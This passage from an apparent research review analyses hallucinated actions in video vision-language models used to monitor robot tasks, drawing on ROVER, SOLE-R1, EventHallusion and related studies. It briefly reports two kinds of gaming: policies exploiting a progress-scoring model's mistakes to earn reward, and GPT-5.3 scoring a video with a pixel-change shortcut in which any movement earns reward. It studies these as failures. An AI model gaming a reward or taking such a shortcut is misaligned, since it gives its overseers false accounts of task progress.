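Setting $\alpha=1$ removes exactly the part of the image representation that points towards the suspected action. $\alpha$ increases as the visual match gets weaker. For the LLaVA models, $\alpha$ is 4 to 5 times one minus the match score, so at a score of 0.5 it is at least 2, which reverses that part rather than just removing it. You et al. found that setting $\alpha$ too high made the output uninformative.

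With SHE, 35.9% of Qwen2.5-VL's captions on *Mementos* contained an invented action, compared with 38.9% to 45.9% with three other correction methods. The margin was smaller for LLaVA-Video, at 46.9% with SHE and 47.8% with the best alternative. These gains are fairly modest, and they come from short sequences (two thirds of those in the test set have 4 to 14 images), so they don't show that SHE stops errors from spreading through a 10-minute video.

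### Attention spread over redundant frames

In the mug video, the gripper may close on air for half a second and then stay still for a minute. The idle frames add thousands of visual tokens but almost no information. Under the attention-dilution hypothesis, these tokens draw attention away from the few that show the missed grasp, so the model relies on what the instruction suggests.

A simplified calculation shows when this could happen. Attention weights are positive and sum to 1. Suppose each of $N$ frames is a single token, one frame shows the miss, and the model gives it a score $\Delta$ higher than each of the others. Its share of the attention is

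$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+N-1}.$$

With $\Delta=3$, the decisive frame's share is 57% among 16 frames but only 7% among 256. With $\Delta=8$, its share is still 92% among 256 frames. A model that clearly picks out the decisive frame can therefore handle many redundant ones. Real models compute many sets of attention weights in parallel, so their behaviour is more complicated.

The same calculation suggests that denser sampling shouldn't cause dilution. A half-second miss takes up about 2.5% of a 20-second video whether the software samples 10 or 30 frames per second, because the faster rate triples the frames of the miss along with all the others. Adding a minute of idle footage, however, reduces that share to about 0.6%.

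Much of the evidence for dilution is correlational. You et al. found that 87% of a model's attention went to text tokens, although nearly 90% of the tokens were visual. This shows an imbalance between text and images, but not that the imbalance caused any particular error or grew with the number of frames.

The supplement to *ELV-Halluc* reports the average position in time of the video frames, weighted by attention, for each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the model wrongly accepted a detail from another event, this average moved further from the target event than it did for the true caption. The shift was almost zero in the first nine layers and reached 0.115 in the deepest ones, compared with 0.058 for invented details. This is consistent with the model drawing on the wrong frames, but mentioning the distracting detail in the caption could have shifted the attention without that shift causing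 the wrong answer.

A model can hallucinate even when its attention to the image is high. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The model wrongly answered "yes", and its total attention to the image was highest at the layer that produced the wrong answer. In a wider set of hallucinated answers, reading out the answer at the layer with the most visual attention gave the correct one in 7.7% of cases, compared with 43% at the layer where attention varied least sharply between neighbouring parts of the image.

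Cao and colleagues used this pattern to reduce hallucinations. Their method finds the layer where attention varies most sharply and lowers the scores of the words that layer favours, without altering attention itself. Its success supports using attention patterns as a warning sign, but doesn't show that they cause the error. The tests discussed here also use still images, so they can't show what happens as frames accumulate.

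*Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) applies the approach to video, using attention to guide changes to a model's internal representations. It evaluates the method on VideoHallucer (videos averaging about 86 seconds) and EventHallusion (about 11 seconds). These benchmarks can show whether such an intervention reduces hallucinations, but they are a poor test of dilution over thousands of redundant frames.

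Experiments that change the input provide better evidence. For 300 of their questions, Gong and colleagues lengthened the video segment containing the information needed to answer. Accuracy hardly changed until the segment was more than eight times its original length. With a fixed number of sampled frames, only about one in eight would show the needed information at that length, so a fair amount of surrounding footage had little effect on these systems' accuracy.

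They found that frames from elsewhere in the video do more harm than missing frames, which is better explained by confusion between events than by dilution from harmless duplicates. The replacement frames came from at least a minute away but kept the original time labels. However, replacing half of the frames lowered scores by no more than about 5 points, and the tests used too few frames to rule out dilution in inputs of several hundred frames.

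A direct test would keep every frame in place and increase the attention weights on the frames that show the miss. If the false report disappeared, attention would be part of the cause. The same increase on randomly chosen frames would be a control.

### Earlier text that outweighs the newest frame

Suppose a robot monitor keeps its earlier descriptions in its context, as ROVER does, and writes "the gripper has grasped the mug" one frame too early. The next frame shows the mug on the table, but the monitor may write "the robot lifts the mug" because that follows naturally from its earlier description.

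Early mistakes can also spread when the first frames are clear, because the original error may come from a user, a guess or another model.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, tested the effect in 4,992 six-turn conversations, each about a single picture. An automated process extracted facts from the picture and changed one, for example by replacing a cheetah with a leopard. The conversation introduced the false fact at the third turn and built on it afterwards. Accuracy fell sharply from the third to the fifth turn, then recovered substantially at the sixth, when the model was prompted to look closely at the image again.

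The recovery suggests that the visual information was still available and that the text had outweighed it. But the sixth turn asked a different question, so the recovery may be partly due to that question being easier. The errors were also planted. A model's own mistakes could be less persuasive than planted ones, or more persuasive because they match what the model already finds likely.

Jiang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. It refreshes the visual features in the middle layers when the model is uncertain, and shifts the word probabilities towards the image when the image and the conversation conflict. They report better results than earlier methods designed for single questions. A simpler option for a robot monitor would be to repeat the question with the current frame and without the earlier descriptions. This would remove the false text, but also correct information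 about what happened before, so it suits "is the mug in the gripper now?" better than "has the robot finished?"

You et al. found a related pattern in descriptions of image sequences. They calculated how often an invented action appeared in the same captions as the real actions around it. Captions with invented actions scored above 0.4 on this measure, while most captions without them scored between 0.05 and 0.15. This fits the idea that a model continues its text with whatever usually comes next. However, LLaVA-OneVision wrote the captions, so if it often invents the same combination of actions, this alone raises the score. The measure also can't separate the influence of the earlier words from that of the scene.

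### What each explanation predicts for a longer input

Only dilution predicts that adding frames in which nothing happens will increase false reports. The other explanations mostly require something else to increase with the frame count.

| Explanation | More frames of the same events | More events | Longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details assigned to the wrong event | Only if they reveal a distracting event that sparser sampling missed | More errors | No direct effect |
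| Early mistakes that spread | Possibly more errors, if early frames distort the reading of later ones | More errors | More errors |
| Diluted attention | More errors if the added frames are idle | More errors if the added events are irrelevant | No direct effect |
| Earlier text that outweighs the frame | Only if the model writes about each frame | Only if the model writes more | More errors |

The clearest conflict is over denser sampling. You et al. found more hallucinations at higher sampling rates, which simple dilution doesn't predict. They attribute this to snowballing, but training mismatch or newly visible events could also explain it.

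The previous section's comparison of idle padding with added events would help tell the explanations apart. More false reports in the padded video would suggest dilution, and a larger increase after adding a grasp of a spoon would suggest confusion between events. If the model's earlier text causes the errors, a monitor that answers once at the end should report fewer false grasps than one that describes every frame of the same video.

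## An experiment on frame count and unusual states in robot video

The missed mug was an invented example, but Schroeder and colleagues, who developed ROVER, produced hundreds of similar failures in a simulator, where software can read every object's position at every frame. They compared models that received a whole video with models that received at most three frames at a time. The two did about equally well on successful attempts, but the whole-video models did much worse on failed ones. Their errors were most common when an unusual state, such as a missed grasp or a drop, occurred with more than ten frames in context.

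### Turning good demonstrations into failed attempts

The videos are based on demonstrations in RoboCasa, a simulator of home kitchens. Four people recorded the demonstrations by steering a simulated robot arm with a 3D mouse. Schroeder and colleagues treat these recordings as expert behaviour and corrupt them with random actions.

They first divide each demonstration into subtasks that each involve one object. For "pick up the mug from the counter and place it in the sink", the subtasks are grasping the mug and placing it. Here is how the procedure could turn the grasp into a failure (the numbers are only for illustration):

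1. Choose a step $q$ of the demonstration, such as step 40, when the gripper is just above the mug.
2. From there, execute $w$ random actions, each drawn with equal probability from everything the arm can do. After 15 of them, the gripper might be 20 cm from where it should be.
3. Either end the recording or begin a recovery.
4. For a recovery, choose a later state of the demonstration, $h$ steps after $q$, and move towards it in $n$ equal steps.

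The state at step $z$ of the recovery is a weighted average of the two endpoints:

$$s_z=(1-\alpha_z)\,s_{\text{deviated}}+\alpha_z\,s_{\text{expert}},\qquad \alpha_z=\frac{z}{n}.$$

With $n=5$, a gripper that starts 20 cm from the expert state moves to within 16, 12, 8, 4 and then 0 cm of it, and the demonstration continues from there. If the random actions begin after the grasp, one of them may open the gripper and drop the mug. Schroeder and colleagues varied the timing, number and size of the deviations, and sometimes placed one inside another. Each frame is an expert state, a non-expert state (during the random actions) or an interpolating state (during the recovery).

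The result is 543 videos of 27 tasks, each in a randomly chosen kitchen. The published counts for the separate groups add up to 547, and Schroeder and colleagues don't explain the difference. They sort the videos into levels by how much of the task the robot completes. Pick-and-place has seven levels: the robot fails to approach the object, approaches it, touches it, picks it up, keeps hold of it, approaches the target location, or places the object there. Each level assumes success at the levels below it, so a level 3 video includes the approach and the contact but no pickup. Videos at lower levels contain more non-expert states.

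### Measuring progress by distance

To score a model's progress estimates, Schroeder and colleagues needed a correct value for every frame. They calculated it from distances in the simulator:

$$y_t=(1-\beta)\,y_t^{\text{grip}}+\beta\,y_t^{\text{goal}}.$$

Here $y_t^{\text{grip}}$ is the sum of the distances between contact points on the gripper and the matching points on the object, and $y_t^{\text{goal}}$ is the object's distance from where it should be at the end of the subtask. The researchers set the weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, by hand for each subtask.

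Straight-line distance can be misleading. To get past a tap, for example, the arm may have to move the mug away from the sink for a moment, which raises $y_t$ although the robot is doing the right thing. The researchers therefore found the points in the demonstration where $y_t$ peaks and added a second term, $u_t$, for how far the whole scene is from the next such point. The total, $d_t=y_t+u_t$, then becomes a progress value:

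$$v_t=\frac{\max(d)-d_t}{\max(d)-\min(d)}.$$

The table works through the grasp with $\beta=0.5$ and invented distances in centimetres. It leaves out $u_t$ for simplicity.

| Moment | Gripper to mug | Mug to lifted position | $d_t$ | Progress $v_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| Just above the mug | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
| After the random actions | 50 | 10 | 30 | 0.14 |
| Back above the mug | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
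| Fingers on the mug | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Mug lifted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Placing the mug in the sink gets its own values from 0 to 1. The researchers add these to the final value of the grasp and rescale the whole list, so lifting the mug counts as 50% of the complete task.

As written, the formula takes its minimum and maximum from the recording it scores, so it overstates progress in failed attempts. Suppose the recording in the table ended right after the random actions. The smallest $d_t$ would then be 10, and the moment just above the mug would get a progress value of 1 instead of 0.71, although the robot never touched the mug. Within a single subtask, this doesn't change the correlation, which ignores differences in scale, but it can make a model that rightly reports little progress look wrong on the study's other measure, the distance between predicted and correct values. The correlations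 are therefore better evidence about failed attempts.

### Similar on successes, worse on failures

Both whole-video baselines ask the model to describe each frame and then give a completion percentage. TemporalConcat presents the frames in order, while Generative Value Learning (GVL) shuffles them so the model can't simply raise its estimate from one frame to the next. The main tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro and video from a camera on the robot's wrist.

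On videos of near-expert behaviour, the progress estimates from ROVER and the baselines had a correlation with true progress near or above 0.5 in most task groups. ROVER and the baselines also made false statements about similar shares of frames. The baselines' progress estimates and descriptions became much less accurate as the videos contained more unusual states. Schroeder and colleagues present most of these results as charts, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their exact size.

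One check that doesn't depend on the progress formula is how closely each method's estimates followed the frame number. In a successful attempt, progress should rise roughly with time, but in a failed one it should stall or fall, so the correlation with frame number should drop. It dropped for the true values and for ROVER, but for both baselines it stayed about the same however many unusual states the video contained. A habit of counting upwards could explain this for TemporalConcat, but not for GVL, which shuffles the frames and so hides their order.

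The descriptions and the progress estimates became less accurate on the same videos. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a false description leads to a wrong estimate, since the model writes the description first. This is plausible, but a model that has misread a frame could get both wrong without one causing the other. They could have tested their explanation by replacing the false descriptions with correct ones and checking whether the estimates improved.

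### Unusual states and long inputs

Schroeder and colleagues also divided the baselines' results by type of state and by the number of frames in context (up to 10, 10 to 20, and 20 to 30). On non-expert states, both baselines gave worse progress estimates and described a larger share of frames falsely, especially with more than 10 frames in context.

It helps that the two measures agree, because correlation can be misleading here. During a short run of random actions, true progress may vary by only a few points. An error of five points then lowers the correlation much more than it would over a full attempt, in which progress goes from 0 to 100%. This narrow range doesn't affect the share of false descriptions.

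The ten-frame boundary comes from how the researchers grouped their data. With only three groups, the results can't show whether errors start to increase at 6 frames or at 14, so ten frames isn't a safe limit for a robot monitor.

Another experiment varied the number of frames used to represent each video of the ten pick-and-place tasks, while keeping the duration and events the same. The videos had 30, 60, 120 or 240 frames, which is a range of about 3 to 24 frames per second of robot time. As the number of frames rose, both baselines became significantly worse at estimating progress and describing frames, while ROVER was less sensitive to the change.

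### Events that never happened

Schroeder and colleagues also asked questions such as "Did the robot pick up the mug? If so, when?" about events that may not have occurred. Both baselines had recall near 100% and precision of 20 to 50% across the groups of tasks. They confirmed almost every event that happened, but at least half of the events they reported never happened.

To interpret the precision, we need to know how many of the events in question really happened. As in the earlier example of ten mug videos, a model that always answers "yes" misses nothing, and its precision equals the share of events that occurred. With $N$ questions, a share $\pi$ of them about real events,

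$$\text{recall}=\frac{\pi N}{\pi N}=100\%,\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\pi N}{N}=\pi.$$

We can estimate $\pi$ for pick-and-place, since each level has the same number of videos. I.e., assuming that the robot drops the object only at level 4, where it picks it up but doesn't keep hold of it:

| Event | Levels at which it happens | Share of videos |
|---|---|---|
| Robot contacts the object | 3 to 7 | 5 of 7 |
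| Robot picks it up | 4 to 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Robot drops it | 4 | 1 of 7 |
| Robot places it at the target | 7 | 1 of 7 |

For one video at each level, that makes 28 questions, about 11 events that happened and 17 that didn't. Answering "yes" every time would give a precision of 39%. It would also give 33% for switching appliances on and off and 40% for turning knobs and taps. The baselines' precision of 20 to 50% is therefore about what a model could get without looking at the video.

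Even a precision of 50% would be poor here. A model that confirmed all 11 real events at that precision would also report 11 of the 17 events that never happened, or 65%. A precision of 20% would require 44 false reports, but only 17 are possible. At least one group of tasks must therefore have had a lower share of real events than the levels suggest. A table showing how often the models reported events that didn't happen would avoid this uncertainty.

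The question-answering step probably also increased the number of false reports. A separate language model answered each question from all the frame descriptions joined together, without access to the video, so one false sentence could be enough for a "yes". If each of 30 descriptions had an independent 2% chance of falsely reporting a pickup, 45% of the videos without a pickup would have at least one such report. With 60 descriptions, 70% would. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so the true effect may be smaller. ROVER's descriptions went through the same step, so this step doesn't explain why ROVER gave more accurate answers.

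The baselines also tended to report events too early. Even when GVL correctly reported that an event occurred, it was much more likely than ROVER to place it before the actual time. Suppose the robot misses the mug at frame 8 and picks it up at frame 20. A model that reports a pickup at frame 8 still gets credit for a correct "yes", because precision and recall don't measure timing. Some of the correct answers may therefore come from a model hallucinating an event that later occurred.

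### Whether the number of frames causes the errors

When a model receives frames one by one in order, the effects of context length and elapsed time are hard to separate. The 25th frame has more frames before it than the fifth, but it also shows a later part of the attempt, when the robot may have knocked the mug over or hidden it behind the gripper. The model could therefore make more errors beyond 10 frames simply because later scenes are harder to read.

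GVL shuffles the frames, so later scenes can appear anywhere in the input, and any extra difficulty they bring should even out. GVL still made more errors beyond 10 frames, so elapsed time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

But "frames in context" may mean something different here, because the published prompt for GVL lists every shuffled frame before the model writes its first answer. If all the frames are already in the input when the model describes the first one, the groups of 10, 20 and 30 frames would reflect how far the model has got through the list. What grows as it goes is mainly its own text, and the previous section described how earlier text can influence a model's answer more than an image does. The pattern that Schroeder and colleagues attribute to a long visual input could partly come from a long written answer.

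The experiment with 30 to 240 frames has the same weakness. With 240 frames, the model produces eight times as many descriptions and percentages as with 30, and a mistake in any of them could affect the next. Neighbouring frames also become more alike, because the gap between them shrinks from about 1/3 of a second to 1/24. In a steady, successful attempt, progress rises by about 3.4 points per frame with 30 frames and 0.4 points with 240. Since the model gives whole percentages, it should often repeat the same number at 240 frames. If it tended to add one point per frame instead, its estimates would soon be far above the robot's actual progress.

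This experiment also doesn't test whether extra frames do more harm in unusual states, because Schroeder and colleagues report its results for all states together. The only evidence on that question comes from the breakdown by context length. They tested only pick-and-place tasks, so the effect could differ for a task such as pressing a button, where one brief contact decides the outcome.

ROVER limits the input to three frames, but it also divides the task into subtasks and keeps less of the model's earlier text, so we can't credit all of its advantage to having fewer frames. I think the experiments make a good case that asking a model to describe a long video frame by frame in one go causes errors, but they don't show how much the images themselves contribute to those errors.

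A fairly simple set of tests could separate these causes. The model could receive 240 frames but describe only 30 of them, which would keep the input long and the answer short. It could also receive 30 frames, each repeated eight times, so the extra images add no information. To separate elapsed time from context, the researchers could insert the same missed grasp early and late in otherwise similar videos. They would need to report the results for expert and non-expert states separately.

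### Random actions and real failures

Real robot policies don't usually fail by moving at random. A policy that misses a mug may close its gripper beside it, lift and continue to the sink, making the right movements without the mug. Random actions are more likely to produce jerky movements in the wrong direction, which could make the failures easier to notice than real ones. The study may therefore underestimate how often models miss failures. It could also overestimate this if models have seen very little video of robots moving randomly. The recoveries are artificial too, because the formula moves the robot straight back towards the demonstration instead of letting it try again.

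Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, provide some evidence from failures that weren't random. They trained robot policies on 40 tasks using only a model's progress estimates as the reward. Policies trained with GPT-5's estimates succeeded at least 50% of the time on seven tasks, and those trained with Gemini's did so on five. The policies that failed had mostly learned behaviour that the model scored highly but that didn't complete the task. The researchers identify three recurring mistakes by the models: missing brief events, misjudging objects that are partly out of view, and giving moderate scores because something looks close to the goal. All three could easily occur with a missed mug.

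These results show that false reports of progress aren't limited to random movements or to Gemini 1.5 Pro. But we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary policies would trigger false reports, because the training rewards a policy for finding the model's mistakes. The results also don't isolate the effect of frame count.

Schroeder and colleagues tested ROVER on 1,000 videos of real robots from 50 datasets. ROVER's estimates of task progress followed the frame number more closely than GVL's on most of the datasets. On the Bridge dataset, for example, the correlation was 0.717 for ROVER and 0.457 for GVL with Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is weak evidence about hallucination, because a model that gave steadily rising estimates without using the video would score 1. ROVER also received the frames in order, while GVL had to work out the order from shuffled images.

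### Other models and later tests

Schroeder and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro (a preview version), GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and ROVER beat both baselines with all three. It also beat them with cameras to the left and right of the robot, although every method was less accurate from there than from the wrist. ROVER's advantage is therefore unlikely to depend on one model or one view. But the researchers didn't repeat the breakdown by type of state and context length for these models, so the finding about unusual states beyond 10 frames still comes only from Gemini 1.5 Pro.

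Nobody can now repeat the main experiment exactly, because Google discontinued Gemini 1.5 Pro on 24 September 2025. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, tested a related claim on Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. They trained one version of a model on the full video so far and another on short clips plus a written summary of the earlier steps. The full-video version was less accurate, and the gap grew as the videos got longer. The researchers attribute this to scattered attention and hallucination, but they measured only the error in the progress estimates. Longer videos also differ in content, and all the videos show successful demonstrations, so this is a partial replication at best.

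The same study includes a less favourable result for ROVER. Gemini 1.5 Pro was no longer available, so Zhang and colleagues ran ROVER with Qwen2.5-VL-72B and compared it with the same model given up to 32 frames from the whole video. The table shows the average error in percentage points for Ego4D and for ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks. The change columns show the error in each method's estimate of how much progress had changed since its previous estimate.

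| Method | ALFRED, progress | ALFRED, change | Ego4D, progress | Ego4D, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video, up to 32 frames | 24.88 | 18.68 | 26.88 | 11.11 |
| ROVER | 29.43 | 11.52 | 39.83 | 6.48 |

ROVER was better at estimating changes but worse at estimating how much of the task was done. So using fewer frames doesn't always help, though this doesn't contradict the original finding about unusual states, because the videos contain only successful demonstrations. Neither method estimated progress well. If true progress were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a model that always answered 50% would have an average error of 25 points, about the same as the whole-video method's.

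Models can estimate progress poorly even without a long video. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) reports that models given a demonstration and a single observation can often tell that a task is unfinished but have trouble estimating how far along it is. Some of the baselines' errors in the ROVER experiment would therefore probably remain with very few frames.

Missing information may matter as much as having too many frames. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tests specialized progress-estimation models in situations where the right answer depends on context. Even with the whole history, the models' estimates were far from true progress, but their errors fell by 77 to 82% once they received the relevant context. Having the information somewhere in a long video was evidently not enough for these models to use it. But a short input can leave it out, as *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) points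 out. For example, if a robot has to rinse a mug and return it to the counter, three recent frames of the mug on the counter may not show whether the robot has finished or hasn't started.

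## Why errors concentrate when a task goes wrong

A model can falsely report a grasp because of poor perception or an expectation of success. Researchers have also blamed the scarcity of failures in training data, a tendency to answer "yes", and the difficulty of defining progress once a robot leaves the demonstrated path. Errors should appear in different places under each explanation.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Where errors should appear |
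|---|---|---|
| Expectation outweighs evidence | The model gives success too high a probability before it considers the frames | On all surprising outcomes, even clearly visible ones, and less often if the model doesn't know the task |
| Failures are rare in training data | The model hasn't learned what a failure looks like | On unfamiliar failures, and less often after training on similar ones |
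| The visual difference is small or hidden | The frames barely distinguish success from failure | On subtle failures and subtle successes, whatever the instruction |
| Models lean towards "yes" | The answer agrees with the question | On questions whose correct answer is "no", even about ordinary events |
| Progress is hard to define | The reference value is debatable | In progress scores, but not in simple statements about contact |

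The explanations can also reinforce one another. For example, training a model mostly on successful attempts can bias it toward predicting success and also gives it few examples from which to learn to recognise failure.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Bayes' rule shows how an expectation can outweigh what the camera shows. It multiplies the odds before seeing the frames by the strength of the evidence in them:

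$$\frac{P(\text{held}\mid\text{frames})}{P(\text{empty}\mid\text{frames})}=\frac{P(\text{held})}{P(\text{empty})}\times\frac{P(\text{frames}\mid\text{held})}{P(\text{frames}\mid\text{empty})}.$$

Suppose a model starts with a 95% probability that the grasp succeeds, or odds of 19 to 1. It then sees frames that are five times as likely if the gripper is empty as if it holds the mug. The odds of success fall to 19 to 5, a probability of about 79%. The model would still report a successful grasp, even though the frames are evidence that the grasp failed.

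The answer reverses only if the evidence for an empty gripper is stronger than 19 to 1. The table shows how this threshold depends on the starting probability.

| Probability of success before the frames | After 5-to-1 evidence for an empty gripper | Evidence needed to reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | More than 1 to 1 |
| 80% | 44% | More than 4 to 1 |
| 95% | 79% | More than 19 to 1 |
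| 99% | 95% | More than 99 to 1 |

Two independent frames, each with 5-to-1 evidence against a 95% expectation, would combine to 25 to 1, enough to outweigh the expectation's 19-to-1 odds. But neighbouring frames from the same camera mostly repeat the same information. If the robot's arm hides the mug, ten frames may provide little more evidence than one.

If the robot succeeds 95% of the time, 79% is the correct estimate. The model errs when it assumes that 95% rate for a robot that fails more often. If a robot misses half its grasps, the same frames imply only a 17% chance of success.

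Errors concentrate in failures even when a model's expectation of success is correct. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and 950 succeed, so the odds of success are 19 to 1. If the video evidence never favors failure by more than 5 to 1, a monitor that always picks the more likely answer will report success every time. It will be right 95% of the time overall but wrong about all 50 failures. Lower accuracy on failures is therefore not enough to show that a model is worse at perceiving failures.

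This calculation shows only that the explanation is plausible. VLMs don't carry it out explicitly, and nobody has measured the two quantities for a VLM watching a grasp.

### Progress estimates that keep rising

In progress scoring, the expectation of success appears as a monotonic progress prior, a tendency to report steadily rising progress whatever the frames show. Training on demonstrations could produce this tendency, because later frames of a successful attempt nearly always show more progress. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* warns that labeling training data by time can conflate elapsed time with real progress.

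The closest evidence on robot video comes from *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which asked VLMs to score the progress of successful and failed attempts. When the models saw a successful demonstration with the correct instruction, their scores were generally reasonable and ended at 1. They often predicted rising progress for failed attempts too. The paper calls this confirmation bias and attributes it to fine-tuning on human feedback, which makes models less likely to contradict a user's assumptions.

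In the main example, GPT-5.3 had to score a video of a robot folding a shirt, but the prompt named the task as "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a short program that measured pixel changes between neighbouring frames, so any movement earned a reward. This is weak evidence that the model's expectations outweighed what it saw, since the program never checked the state of the shirt. The model may have taken a shortcut instead of misreading the video.

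A smooth rise in scores can also come from interpolation. When Memmel and colleagues had a model score progress from a written description alone, it often either gave zero throughout or classified the attempt as a success and interpolated from 0 to 1. In the second case, one error about the outcome would produce a series of wrong scores.

Telling a model that robots can fail doesn't reliably solve the problem. For SOLE-R1, Schroeder and colleagues told Gemini that progress could rise or fall at any step and asked it to estimate conservatively when in doubt. As described earlier, policies trained on Gemini's estimates still fell short on most tasks. The warning may have helped somewhat, since they didn't compare results without it. The prompt also included Gemini's previous estimate, which could carry an earlier mistake forward even though the prompt said the estimate might be inaccurate.

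Some models don't show a steady rise in estimated progress. *ARS* (2026), a reward system for robot learning, examined 3,098 attempts for which its predicted outcome was the same with and without information about the result. When it had that information, estimated progress stayed flat or fell in 21.45% of the intervals between frames on predicted successes, and rose in 23.38% of the intervals on predicted failures. This system's estimates therefore don't simply rise over time, though these figures don't show whether the falls matched real setbacks. R²VLM, another model in the same comparison, often repeated an early estimate, so 79.5% of the video segments showed no change. Repeating an estimate is a failure to follow the frames, but it is different from a monotonic progress prior.

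### Surprising events in ordinary video

Tests on general video more carefully separate what a model expects from what the video shows. *EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) has 711 questions about 400 mostly short videos. Some videos show only rare events, others mix rare and common events, and the rest show only common ones. An event counted as rare only if three annotators agreed that it was uncommon.

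The most useful comparison is between the all-rare and all-common videos. For both, the yes/no question is about a common event that didn't happen, so the correct answer is "no". The table gives the percentage accuracy of seven of the 11 models.

| Model | Video of a common event | Video of a rare event |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.1 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4V | 92.2 | 57.9 |
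| VILA | 83.3 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 71.6 | 49.1 |
| Video-LLaVA | 41.2 | 30.7 |
| ShareGPT4Video | 6.9 | 11.4 |

Ten of the 11 models did worse on rare events. A habit of answering "yes" would lower scores on other events too, so it can't easily explain the difference. But the rare events were shown in different videos, where the false event may have looked more like the real one. People answered almost every question correctly, so the evidence was visible to them. Two models were also tested on objects and recognised them about as well as people did, which suggests that the main difficulty was with the events.

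The mixed videos most closely resemble a robot attempt that goes normally except for one missed grasp. When describing videos freely, nine of the 11 models did worse on mixed videos than on videos of rare events alone. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 58.7% to 42.0%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that common events distract the models. On yes/no questions, however, all 11 models did better on the mixed videos. Some of these questions ask whether anything unexpected happened, and the correct answer is "yes", so the scores aren't directly comparable.

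Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove the expectation from the answer. Their method runs the model on the full set of frames and again on a smaller set, which preserves the objects but weakens the information about motion. It then lowers the scores of answers that the model favours with the smaller set:

$$z=(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{full}}-\alpha\,z_{\text{reduced}}.$$

If expectation caused most of the errors, accuracy should have risen most on rare events. Overall accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points for the three models tested, but on rare events LLaVA-NeXT-Video and VideoChat2 gained less than 2 points each, and VILA lost 2.6. These results give the explanation little support, though they don't disprove it, because the reduced set may still contain useful evidence.

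Counterfactual videos, which show an outcome that contradicts common experience, create a sharper conflict. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes VideoHallu, a 2025 benchmark with 987 synthetic videos and 3,233 questions. In one video, a watermelon remains intact after being shot, but a model may report that it breaks. The survey's highest score on the benchmark is 57.7, from a model further trained on counterintuitive videos. Synthetic videos can also be hard to interpret for other reasons, so testing the model on a matching video in which the watermelon breaks would show whether the surprising outcome is the problem.

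More recent work suggests that better visual representations can reduce these errors. In *Enhancing Video Representations with Spatiotemporal-Semantic Residual to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to adjust the vision encoder's output while keeping the language model frozen. They report that this reduced LLaVA-NeXT-Video's hallucination rate on EventHallusion by 40.69%, which suggests that the errors come from weak visual evidence as well as from the model's expectations. But the network also learned to make the training answers more likely, so it could have shifted the balance between "yes" and "no" without improving perception.

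Most models tested on EventHallusion are old, and GPT-4o already scored 91.9% overall on its yes/no questions. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in current models.

### Motion and the habit of answering "yes"

A missed grasp and a successful one show the same gripper and mug, so a model has to follow the motion to tell them apart. *MHBench* (Kong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,200 videos of 20 actions, including picking something up. The videos show each action completed, its opposite and an incomplete version. For rolling up a sheet of paper, the opposite is unrolling it, and the incomplete version might show only a hand resting on the paper.

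The researchers asked 11 open models two questions about each video. The correct answer was "yes" to one and "no" to the other. As in ELV-Halluc, a pair counted only if the model answered both questions correctly. Only three models beat the 25% expected from random guessing, and the best reached 33.5%. Models that rely on the objects in view would do badly on this test even if they had no expectation of success.

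The models also vary in how strongly they lean towards answering "yes". VideoLaVIT answered 99.6% of the "yes" questions correctly and none of the "no" questions. MiniGPT4-Video answered 38.3% of the "yes" questions correctly and 91.2% of the "no" questions. Seven models did better on the "yes" questions and four on the "no" questions. On a robot, a model that leans towards "no" would report fewer grasps that didn't happen but miss more that did.

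Kong and colleagues found signs that one model had detected more of the motion than its answers suggested. They compared its output on each video with its output on the same video played backwards, then amplified the difference. The reversed video keeps the same objects, so subtracting its output removes most of what the model infers from the objects alone. With their preferred setting, the calculation for each possible next token was

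$$z=11\,z_{\text{forward}}-10\,z_{\text{reversed}}.$$

For VideoChat2-Mistral, the share of correct pairs rose from 19.4% to 36.3%. The model had picked up some information about direction, but other influences outweighed it. For the older VideoChat2, the share fell from 31.5% to 29.2%, so this result doesn't apply to every model.

A tendency to answer "yes" also can't explain false statements in free descriptions, which don't involve a yes/no question. In the ROVER experiment, both the descriptions and the progress estimates got worse on non-expert states. But the tendency to agree can extend beyond yes/no questions, because an instruction such as "pick up the mug" already suggests what the description should contain.

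### Failures that are rare or hard to see

Most robot datasets contain far more successes than failures. Even in ReSTEP, the dataset from *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, error frames make up only about 0.1% of the annotated frames for one task and 3% for the other. Researchers sometimes play successful demonstrations backwards to create examples of falling progress, but a reversed grasp shows the robot putting a mug down neatly, which is very different from the mug slipping.

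The rarity of failures could make a model expect success more often, or it could leave the model unable to recognise a failure. The second problem weakens the evidence in the earlier calculation. If a model hasn't learned what an empty gripper looks like after a failed grasp, frames that should provide 20-to-1 evidence of failure may provide only 2-to-1. Telling the model how often the robot fails could correct its expectation, but wouldn't teach it to recognise a failure.

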